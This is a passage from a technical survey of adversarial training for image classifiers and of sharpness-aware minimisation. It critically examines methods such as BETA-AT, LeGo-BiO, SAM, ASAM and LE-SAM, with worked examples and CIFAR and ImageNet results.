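| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.63 | 51.34 | 51.55 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 32.31 | 33.39 | 33.75 | 33.99 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.39 | 28.49 | 28.19 | 28.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 15.33 | 16.68 | 16.66 | 15.46 |

DS-BLO leads in three of the four settings, by at most 0.6 points over TRADES, and trails TRADES by 1.2 points in the fourth. These figures are probably not comparable with AutoAttack results. The 50.63% for PGD training is identical to the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured under a 50-step PGD attack, and they measured only 47.05% under AutoAttack.

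DS-BLO still needs derivatives of the attacker's objective. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) consider a learner who sees only the perturbations an attacker returns. Their method, LeGo-BiO, estimates the implicit gradient by changing one weight, getting a new perturbation from the attacker and dividing the change in the perturbation by the change in the weight. It combines this estimate with exact gradients of the learner's loss.

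With ε = 10/255 on CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues tested PreActResNet-18 networks with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18 | 39.08 |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04 | 39.84 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 71.40 | 36.44 |
| Fast-AT | 73.34 | 32.56 |

LeGo-BiO came close to Fast-BAT without access to the attacker's objective. However, the comparison does not include ordinary PGD training, so it is unclear whether estimating the implicit term is better than ignoring it. The methods also used different learning-rate schedules. LeGo-BiO's rate varied between 0 and 2.0, while the others used constant rates of 0.05 or 0.1, although Fast-AT normally relies on a varying rate.

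Computation time is a more serious obstacle. A full round of updates needs one attack for each weight plus one more, and this network has 11,172,170 weights. Even if each attack took a millisecond, one round would take about three hours. Qiu and colleagues say that the full method suits problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables, and they leave to future work versions that sample a few weights at a time. It is therefore unclear how they applied the full method to a network of this size.

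The finite differences can also fail when the attack uses gradient signs. From a fixed starting point, a small change to one weight usually leaves every sign unchanged, so the estimated implicit gradient is zero. When a sign flips, the perturbation jumps, and dividing the jump by a tiny change in the weight gives a huge estimate. The convergence proof excludes such attacks by assuming the perturbation varies smoothly with the weights.

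## Giving the attacker and the defender different losses

Fast-AT and Fast-BAT give the attacker a separate objective to reduce computation. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the attacker should have its own objective even if computation were unlimited. Standard adversarial training is zero-sum, so any increase in the attacker's payoff is an equal increase in the learner's loss. They consider this a mistake when cross-entropy replaces the count of errors.

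### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Errors are what matter. The real aim is to minimise the share of inputs that some perturbation within the budget can push into a wrong class.
2. Neither player can follow the gradient of an error count, so both use cross-entropy in its place, as a surrogate. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error.
3. The learner minimises, and for a minimiser an upper bound is safe. If the bound is low, the error must be low too.
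4. The attacker maximises, and for a maximiser an upper bound is unsafe. The bound can rise as high as you like while the error stays at zero.
5. The learner should therefore minimise an upper bound on the error, while the attacker should maximise a lower bound or the error itself.

Step 2 needs the cross-entropy to be divided by ln 2 to make it an upper bound on the classification error. A misclassified input can have a probability of almost one half on the correct class, which gives a cross-entropy of about ln 2, or 0.69, while the error counts as 1. The rest of the argument stays the same.

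Cross-entropy can assign a higher loss to a correct answer than to a wrong one with as few as three classes, and Robey and colleagues illustrate step 4 with more classes. With ten classes, a model can answer correctly while giving the correct class a probability of only 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10, for a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21. If it instead gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would therefore choose the first input, which the model still classifies correctly.

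The conflict grows with the number of classes. With K classes, a correct answer can have a loss of almost ln K, because the winning probability only has to exceed 1/K, whereas a wrong answer can have a loss as low as ln 2. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore come from either a correct or a wrong answer, and with a thousand classes the range is 0.69 to 6.91. With two classes the range is empty, so the argument applies only to three or more. If m is the negative margin (the wrong score minus the right one), the two-class loss is log(1 + eᵐ), which always rises with m, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also has the highest negative margin.

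The example uses two made-up sets of probabilities, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. In Croce and Hein's averages over 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to a margin-type loss lowered measured robust accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, which gives some idea. Part of that drop came from vanishing gradients, which is a different problem.

### What the min-max problem still guarantees

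Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This is right about attacks used for testing but too strong for training. Let δ_M be the perturbation with the highest negative margin. Then for every example,

$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\frac{\ell(\theta,x+\delta_M,y)}{\ln 2}\;\le\;\frac{\max_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)}{\ln 2}$$

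The first inequality holds because δ_M causes an error whenever any perturbation does, and the loss on an error is at least ln 2. The second holds because no loss can exceed the maximum. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the quantity on the right. If the loss at the exact worst perturbations averaged 0.069 over the inputs, at most 10% of those inputs could have an adversarial example.

The min-max problem therefore still has a guarantee, but the new formulation has a tighter one. The difference matters most for networks that are unsure among many classes, where the right-hand side can be far above the true error. Both guarantees assume that the attack finds the exact maximum, which PGD is not guaranteed to do for either loss.

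### Reflected cross-entropy

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) makes a similar argument for binary classification. The learner minimises the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin (y times the score), while the attacker maximises its reflection, −log(1 + eᶻ). The reflected loss is always negative, so it lies below the error count.

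Both losses fall as z rises, so they have the same exact maximiser. The reflected loss can help the attacker because it is much steeper when the model is confidently right. At z = 10, its slope in z has a magnitude of almost 1, compared with about 0.00005 for the ordinary loss. An attack whose step length depends on the size of the gradient will therefore barely move on the ordinary loss but take much larger steps on the reflected loss. An attack that uses only gradient signs will take the same steps on both.

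Their experiment on telling the digits 0 and 1 apart fits this account. On a normally trained network, FGSM caused an error rate of 23.6% with either loss. PGD under an ℓ2 budget caused 0.3% with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected one. Training against the reflected ℓ2 attack reduced the error under that attack from 3.4% to 0.8%.

The benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10. With 16 attack steps and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.9% with the ordinary loss and 48.8% with the reflected loss, and the difference was just as small in most other settings. Robey and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the approach improves robustness, but do not mention this result.

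It is not a clean test of their method, however, because with ten classes Mianjy and Arora attacked only the wrong class that was currently most likely. They also show that this shortcut can fail. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the input is (1, 0), so the scores are 2, 1 and 0. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the second class can never overtake the first, because its score is always half as large. But moving to (1, 0.3) raises the third score to 3 and changes the answer, which an attacker who targets only the second class would miss.

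### The BETA attack

The best targeted attack (BETA) of Robey and colleagues avoids this by trying every wrong class:

1. For each wrong class j, start from a perturbation within the budget.
2. Take T gradient steps that raise the score of class j minus the score of the correct class, projecting back onto the allowed set after each. A standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each pixel, chooses the steps.
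3. Compare the results and return the perturbation with the highest negative margin.

If each search finds its maximum, a positive result means the attack has found an adversarial example, and a negative result proves that none exists. But a deep network's margin has many local maxima, so in practice a failed BETA attack proves no more than a failed PGD attack does.

Robey and colleagues give a linear example with three classes in which the attacker's choice of loss determines whether the attack succeeds. The scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Changing x₁ raises the score of one wrong class and lowers that of the other, and cross-entropy counts both effects. The cross-entropy attacker therefore changes only x₂, by the full 0.8. The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is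 still correct, with a loss of 0.97. BETA targets only the third class and increases both coordinates by 0.57. The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, even though the cross-entropy loss is lower, at 0.92.

The parts of BETA had appeared in earlier work. Carlini and Wagner used the negative margin for attacks in 2016. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) trained networks on a one-step attack aimed at the most confusing class, to avoid masked gradients. Robey and colleagues also credit Gowal and colleagues, who found in 2019 that attacks aimed at several target classes estimate robustness more accurately. Gowal and colleagues analysed the attack theoretically only for linear functions and did not use it for training. BETA adds the argument for general networks and a training method based on it.

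### Training with BETA

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) runs BETA on each training example and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed input. The attack requires a lot of computation because it repeats the search for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, ten steps for each of nine wrong classes take 90 gradients per example, plus one for the weights, compared with a total of 11 for ten-step PGD. On ImageNet, there would be 999 wrong classes to search. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA-AT uses significantly more resources than PGD training or TRADES.

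The weight update in the published algorithm treats the perturbation as a constant, so it omits the implicit term, which is the part of the gradient that accounts for the attacker's response to new weights. The paper does not discuss this omission. In the min-max problem, the implicit term is zero when the perturbation is an exact maximiser that varies smoothly with the weights. Here the attacker maximises the margin and the learner minimises cross-entropy, so the term may not be zero even if the attack is perfect.

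The three-class example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the first score is −ax₂, with a = 1 at the start, and a increases slightly. With the BETA perturbation fixed, the loss falls at a rate of 0.26. But the increase in a also turns the attacker's best direction towards x₂, which raises the loss at a rate of 0.08. The net rate of decrease is 0.18, so the fixed-perturbation gradient overstates the improvement by almost half. Both gradients have the same sign here, but that is not guaranteed in a deep network, and the case for the bilevel formulation is somewhat weaker if training does not follow its gradient.

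Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives more weight to those with a higher negative margin. They justify it by saying that the smoothed maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum, but it is an upper bound. If two wrong classes both have a negative margin of −0.1, the true maximum is −0.1 and no error occurs, but the smoothed maximum is −0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.59, when their temperature constant is 1.

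### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues used BETA, with 30 steps per class, to test nine trained CIFAR-10 models that were among the most robust on a public leaderboard. Its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast on average. These results support using a margin loss on every class, but they don't favour BETA over existing attacks of that kind. Targeted APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, also ran for 30 steps and gave a lower or equal estimate on all nine models. None of the comparisons included a defence known to mask gradients, where attacks' estimates vary most.

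Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with a budget of 8/255 and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, with the last one. They included TRADES and MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. The number after each method is the number of attack steps used in training. Entries are percentages, given as best / last, and the final column gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks (FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and APGD).

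| Training method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | APGD | Lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 44.36 / 42.62 | 43.64 / 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 43.34 / 41.33 | 43.34 / 40.97 |
| MART, 10 | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 45.00 / 42.90 | 44.81 / 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 41.44 / 41.02 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
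| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.32 / 44.12 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 45.27 / 45.25 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, changing the attacker's loss made little difference to robustness. With ten steps each, PGD training and BETA-AT are level under APGD. BETA-AT is 0.7 points higher on the lowest figure and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. The difference is much larger at the last checkpoint, where PGD training has lost 6.5 points under the 40-step attack and ten-step BETA-AT has lost 0.2.

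APGD is normally a stronger attack than plain PGD, yet at the last checkpoint the PGD-trained network has 42.62% accuracy under APGD and only 39.45% under PGD. The MART network shows the same reversal, with 42.90% under APGD and 41.55% under PGD. BETA-AT's lead over PGD training at this checkpoint depends on the attack, and falls from 5.6 points under 40-step PGD to 1.5 under APGD. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure for each network is the safest, and on that measure BETA-AT still leads by 4.7 points. The reversals suggest that APGD was not working properly on the PGD-trained and MART networks, and AutoAttack results for the same checkpoints would have been more convincing.

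### Does the wrong surrogate cause robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. In these runs, it happens after the learning rate drops at epoch 100. Robey and colleagues attribute it to an improper surrogate and say that the correct formulation is enough to solve it. The table shows only that BETA-AT overfitted very little in these runs.

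Besides changing the loss, BETA-AT runs nine searches per example instead of one, and it can target a different class each time an example comes up. The paper doesn't compare it with PGD training that also runs nine searches per example but maximises cross-entropy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The proposed cause of robust overfitting, a misaligned attacker, also lacks a mechanism. Misalignment might explain low robust accuracy in general, but robust overfitting is a growing gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, and the attacker uses the same loss on both.

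Two-class problems offer an easy test of whether the mismatch alone causes robust overfitting. The two losses have the same maximisers in that setting, so if the mismatch were the only cause, exact attacks should produce no robust overfitting. Other methods, such as perturbing the weights as well as the inputs, also reduce robust overfitting, which would be surprising if the surrogate were the whole cause.

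There seems to be no published independent test of BETA-AT. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats the experiments and the claim. Khanduri and colleagues did not include BETA-AT when they compared bilevel methods with PGD training and TRADES.

### Surrogates that remain valid under attack

Step 3 of the argument, that minimising an upper bound is safe for the learner, also needs qualifying. A low bound guarantees a low error, but the weights that minimise the bound may not minimise the error. A surrogate loss is called consistent if pushing its average towards the lowest achievable value also pushes the error towards its lowest achievable value, and calibrated if the same holds for each input separately. For ordinary classification the two properties are equivalent, and common convex losses such as cross-entropy have both.

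A convex surrogate loss such as cross-entropy can be lower for a classifier that makes more errors under attack. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A classifier that gives a score of 1 to the whole ball of perturbed inputs is wrong half the time, which is the best possible, and has an average cross-entropy of 0.81. A second classifier gives scores that vary from −0.01 to 0.01 within the ball. The attacker can always find a point with the wrong sign, so this classifier is wrong every time, yet its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.70, close to the minimum of 0.69.

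Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that convex losses, including the worst-case convex losses used in adversarial training, are not calibrated for several model classes, such as neural networks with one hidden layer. They showed that certain non-convex losses are calibrated, but that calibration no longer implies consistency under attack, and that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, also found that no convex surrogate is calibrated or consistent in this setting.

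Bao and colleagues (2020) proposed calibrated losses for linear classifiers and concluded that these losses were also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues refuted the consistency claim, but accepted the calibration results apart from small differences in definition and extended them to more models. Robey and colleagues misdescribe this literature as a dispute over whether convex losses are calibrated, in which Awasthi and colleagues challenged the negative result of Bao and colleagues.

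Giving the attacker a margin loss does not fix the calibration problem. With two classes, a margin attacker and a cross-entropy attacker choose the same perturbations, so BETA-AT minimises the kind of worst-case convex loss that Awasthi and colleagues proved uncalibrated. Robey and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of BETA to future work.

The negative results are also less damaging than they sound. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) argues that convex losses are not a problem if the threshold between the classes is chosen well. In the example, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.02 puts the second classifier's whole ball on one side and lowers its error to one half. The paper also proves that adversarial training can reach the lowest possible robust error in an idealised setting. For linear classifiers, *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces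 with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarial training with a convex surrogate comes close to the lowest robust error, even when no flat boundary separates the classes. This is a weaker guarantee than consistency, so it does not contradict the negative results.

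## Sharpness-aware minimisation: the worst case over weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model against the worst small change to its weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues proposed it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to improve generalisation, which is a model's performance on data outside its training set, rather than to defend against an attacker who alters the weights.

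A large network can fit its training data with many settings of the weights, and some of these generalise much better than others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in the 1990s that the better ones lie in flat regions, where the loss stays low if the weights move a little. Keskar and colleagues added evidence in 2016, when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation. SAM turns this idea into a training objective.

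### The objective and its one-step solution

Let L(θ) be the average loss over the training set. The sharpness at θ is the most that this loss can rise when the weights move by at most ρ:

$$\text{sharpness}(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+v)-L(\theta)$$

SAM minimises the training loss plus the sharpness, which add up to the loss at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+v)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

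The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Both players use the same loss L, so this is a min-max problem. A single v applies to the whole training set here, whereas adversarial training gives each example its own perturbation δ.

Foret and colleagues approximate the inner maximum as FGSM does, by treating the loss as linear. It then rises by g·v, where g is the gradient of L with respect to the weights, and the best v has length ρ and points along g:

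$$v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Each training update then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch and compute its gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move to the perturbed weights θ + v.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss there.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step against the gradient from step 3.

Each update takes two backward passes instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. In 2020, Wu and colleagues proposed almost the same step for adversarial training and called it adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

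Step 4 leaves out the implicit term, which accounts for the change in v as θ changes and is generally not zero after a single inner step. Computing it requires products with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and Foret and colleagues dropped it to save time. When they included it for one CIFAR-10 network, the test error rose, and they had no explanation for this. The updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and diverged near convergence.

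### A worked example

The loss L = ½(10θ₁² + θ₂²) has curvature 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. At θ = (0.1, 1) its gradient is (10 × 0.1, 1) = (1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent moves both weights equally. With ρ = 0.1, SAM perturbs each weight by 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071, and the gradient at the perturbed weights is (1.71, 1.07). SAM's update is therefore 71% larger than gradient descent's in the steep direction and 7% larger in the flat one.

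| Method | Perturbation v | Loss at θ + v | Gradient for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | 0.550 | (1, 1) |
| SAM | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.719 | (1.71, 1.07) |
| SAM with the dropped term | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.719 | (1.93, 1.05) |
| Exact inner maximum | (0.087, 0.049) | 0.725 | (1.87, 1.05) |

In this case, including the dropped term brings the update closer to the exact one, so the mathematics does not imply that including it will always give poor results, as it did on CIFAR-10.

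On a quadratic loss with curvature hᵢ in direction i, SAM multiplies component i of the gradient g by 1 + ρhᵢ/‖g‖. This multiplier grows as the gradient shrinks, so SAM's updates, unlike those of gradient descent, don't shrink to zero near a minimum. In a direction of curvature h, the weights keep jumping by about ρh times the learning rate. The jumps are larger in narrower valleys, which makes it harder for training to settle there.

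### Accuracy in the original experiments

The 2020 results established SAM as a practical method, though newer models have lower error rates. Each entry is the percentage of test images that the network misclassified. "Heavy regularisation" means that training already used ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of changes to the training images.

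| Dataset and network | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 200 epochs | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet, heavy regularisation | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 200 epochs | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet, heavy regularisation | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 400 epochs | 20.9 | 18.4 |

The CIFAR comparison is fair in terms of computation because Foret and colleagues also ran standard training for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two results. SAM helped in every setting, but least where other techniques already limited overfitting. On ImageNet, extending training from 200 to 400 epochs raised ResNet-152's error from 20.3% to 20.9% with standard training, but barely changed it with SAM.

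SAM's largest gains came when training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, standard training reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images and SAM reached 77.9%. MentorMix, a more complex method designed for wrong labels, reached 81.0%.

SAM also found flatter minima, as intended. In one CIFAR-10 network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, was about 24 after standard training and 1.0 after SAM. This does not show that the flatness caused the better accuracy, since SAM changes the whole course of training.

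### The generalisation bound

Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a theorem. Write L_D(θ) for the expected loss on new data. With high probability over the choice of training set,

$$L_D(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v)+h\big(\|\theta\|_2^2/\rho^2\big)$$

where h is an increasing function. The first term on the right is SAM's inner maximum, and the weight decay in the objective stands in for the second.

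The proof starts from PAC-Bayes theory, a set of results about models with random weights. Foret and colleagues add Gaussian noise to θ and bound the noisy model's expected loss on new data by its average training loss plus a penalty. They then assume that the noise does not lower the loss on new data, so the bound also applies to θ itself. They expect this assumption to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights. Nearly all the noise vectors are shorter than ρ, so the average training loss under noise is at most about the maximum training loss within distance ρ of θ.

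For realistic networks, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With k weights, n training examples and losses between 0 and 1, the proof notes that the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever

$$\|\theta\|_2^2>\rho^2\big(e^{4n/k}-1\big)$$

For an 18-layer network with 11.2 million weights, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ρ = 0.05, this happens once the length of the weight vector exceeds about 0.0067, so a single weight of 0.01 is enough.

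*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a version of the bound that replaces the inner maximum with the training loss plus a multiple of the largest Hessian eigenvalue. This version keeps the assumption about noise and multiplies the eigenvalue by the number of weights, so the bound is also very loose for large networks.

The bound is loose, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that it also fails to rank training methods correctly. The proof concerns random weight noise, and the step to the worst case only weakens the bound, so if the proof explained SAM's success, training with random noise should work at least as well. They compared four methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: standard training, random weight noise, SAM with one perturbation for the whole training set, and SAM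 with a separate perturbation for each batch of 128 examples. Random noise helped only marginally, and SAM with separate perturbations was the only method that improved accuracy substantially.

Choosing the perturbation v separately for each batch gives the weakest bound of the three perturbation methods, because it can raise the inner maximum but never lower it. Suppose moving one weight by v changes the loss on one example by +v and on another by −v. A shared perturbation leaves the average loss unchanged. Separate perturbations, +ρ for the first example and −ρ for the second, raise it by ρ.

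### Why the batch size matters

In practice, SAM reduces sharpness averaged over small groups of m examples, where each group has its own worst-case weight perturbation. Foret and colleagues call this m-sharpness. They found that networks generalised better as m fell, and that m-sharpness predicted generalisation better when m was small. Their theorem covers only the case where m equals the size of the whole training set.

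Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two possible reasons why small groups help. The first was that the loss might be simpler with fewer examples, so that a single gradient step might come closer to the true maximum. One step can fall far short of the maximum, since 100 steps found up to ten times the rise in loss. But training with ten steps instead of one did not noticeably reduce the test error, and on CIFAR-10 it mainly changed the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05. The second possible reason was batch normalisation, whose regularising effect depends on the number of examples in a group, but small groups helped just as clearly in networks without it.

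Foret and colleagues had also found that extra inner steps had little effect on test error. On CIFAR-10, going from one inner step to five raised their estimate of the final sharpness from 0.17 to 2.26, but the test error stayed at 2.77%. On CIFAR-100, extra steps reduced the error by about 0.1 percentage points.

A stronger inner search can matter much more in adversarial training than in SAM, since training on single-step FGSM examples can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. If SAM's benefit came from lowering the true worst-case loss over the weights, a stronger search should help SAM too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attribute the benefit to implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They proved that, on certain problems with diagonal linear networks, SAM reaches solutions that generalise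 better than those found by gradient descent. These networks are linear models whose coefficients are products of trainable weights. The advantage is larger when each example has its own perturbation. They also observed related effects in deep networks, which the proof does not cover.

### Rescaled weights and adaptive sharpness

A more basic problem with sharpness is that two settings of the weights can compute the same function and have very different sharpness. For example, suppose a network with one ReLU unit and score b·ReLU(ax) is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same score for every input and zero training loss. With ρ = 0.1, the loss can rise to 0.011 around the first setting. Around the second, increasing b from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the score and raises the loss to 0.5, about 47 times as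 much.

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that in a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian is zero. An older measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, cannot distinguish between these minima, because it is infinite for every minimum with non-zero layers. Generalisation depends only on the function, so neither measure can determine it without some restriction on how the weights are scaled.

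*ASAM* (2021) introduces adaptive sharpness to remove this dependence. In the common form that *SAMSON* (2022) gives, the budget limits each weight's change relative to its size:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|v/|\theta|\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v),\qquad v=\rho\,\frac{\theta^2 g}{\|\theta g\|_2}$$

Here the division, squares and products apply to each weight separately, and v again solves the linearised problem. In the ReLU example, the worst perturbation now increases each weight by about 7.1%, whatever a and b are. The score rises to 1.146 and the loss to 0.011 at both settings.

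The correction assumes that large weights can tolerate large changes. In the earlier quadratic example, the second weight is ten times as large as the first, so ASAM's perturbation is (0.001, 0.0995) and its gradient is (1.01, 1.10). ASAM thus changes the gradient more in the flat direction than in the steep one, the reverse of what SAM does. That is reasonable if the first weight is small only because of scaling, but not if the curvature in its direction is a real property of the function.

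### Flatness as a predictor of accuracy

A flatter minimum can generalise worse, even without artificial rescaling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared networks that fitted the training data perfectly and used the same weight decay. A network trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than one trained normally on batches of 128, but had a higher test error. The error was 6.80% versus 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% versus 25.06% on CIFAR-100. Among networks trained with the same batch size, m-sharpness ranked SAM ahead of standard training, but no radius ρ gave the right order for all four combinations of training method and batch size.

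A linear two-class model helps explain why. Perturbing an input by ε lowers the margin by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, whereas perturbing the weights by ρ lowers it by up to ρ times the length of the input, which doesn't depend on the weights θ. With a separate perturbation for each example, sharpness can therefore distinguish linear classifiers only by their margins on the training data. Under cross-entropy, two classifiers with very large margins both have almost zero sharpness, even if one does much better on new data.

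Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether sharpness correlates with generalisation across a wider range of models, mostly transformers (the architecture behind current language models). They found no strong correlation, even for adaptive sharpness. Sharpness correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the setup. This could explain some of the earlier evidence linking flatness to better generalisation, since a study that varies mainly one setting may find a correlation that disappears when others vary too. In several cases, sharper models had lower error on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set.

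Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, separated the possibilities in two-layer ReLU networks. Depending on the data and the architecture, they found three situations:

- Every flattest model generalises, so minimising sharpness is enough.
- Some flattest models do not generalise, and sharpness-minimising algorithms fail.
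- Some flattest models do not generalise, but the algorithms still find ones that do.

SAM's gains in accuracy are well documented, but flatness alone does not explain them. The third case is the strongest evidence of this, because something other than flatness must be leading the algorithm to the good solutions.

### Fixing the rise in loss instead of the radius

Researchers continue to redesign the inner step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, start from the fact that SAM's linear approximation raises the loss by ρ‖g‖. For most of training this is larger than the contribution from curvature, although flatness is a matter of curvature. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the approximate rise in loss at a budget σ and computes the radius from it:

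$$\rho_t=\frac{\sigma}{\|g\|_2}$$

In the quadratic example, σ = 0.141 again gives a radius of 0.1. The point (0.01, 0.1) is ten times closer to the minimum, so the gradient there is a tenth as long and the radius grows to 1, about ten times the distance to the minimum. To prevent such large perturbations, LE-SAM caps the radius and reduces σ to zero over the final epochs.

Wang and colleagues report the following test accuracies, in per cent. Eigen-SAM, from *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adjusts the perturbation using an estimate of the Hessian's steepest direction.

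| Training method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.31 | 81.55 | 76.02 |
| SAM | 80.17 | 83.42 | 76.70 |
| ASAM | 80.68 | 83.63 | 76.68 |
| Eigen-SAM | 80.52 | 83.54 | 76.94 |
| LE-SAM | 81.51 | 84.91 | 77.41 |

On CIFAR-10, where there was less room for improvement, LE-SAM beat SAM by only 0.08 points with ResNet-18, less than the variation between runs. LE-SAM also produced a lower top eigenvalue than SAM on CIFAR-100.

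The theory behind LE-SAM is less convincing than its results. Wang and colleagues argue that the first-order rise is now the constant σ, so it has no gradient and only curvature drives the update. But the algorithm holds v fixed when it differentiates, so the product g·v still changes with θ through g. Its derivative is Hv, where H is the Hessian, which is the correction SAM makes but with a different radius. To first order, SAM penalises the length of the gradient, while LE-SAM penalises the logarithm of that length. LE-SAM is better understood as SAM with a radius that adapts to the gradient, and the final reduction of σ may account for part of its gain.

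### Searching for the direction of the maximum

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examine why a gradient computed at θ + v should be useful for updating θ. They plotted the loss around a network during training and found that SAM's gradient, when applied at θ, points more directly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at θ does. Stepping against it therefore moves the weights more directly away from that peak.

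The quadratic example behaves this way. The direction from θ to the true worst point is 29° from the steep axis, while SAM's gradient is 32° from that axis and the ordinary gradient is 45° from it. Moving 0.1 along SAM's gradient raises the loss to 0.7251, almost the maximum of 0.7254. Moving the same distance along the ordinary gradient raises it to 0.7189.

This can fail with several inner steps. The path may curve, so that the last gradient points towards the peak from the end of the path but not from θ. Chen and Zhou give this as the reason multi-step SAM gives disappointing results. But it applies only to searches that stop short of the maximum, because at an exact maximum on the edge of an ℓ2 ball, the gradient points straight outwards, in the same direction as v.

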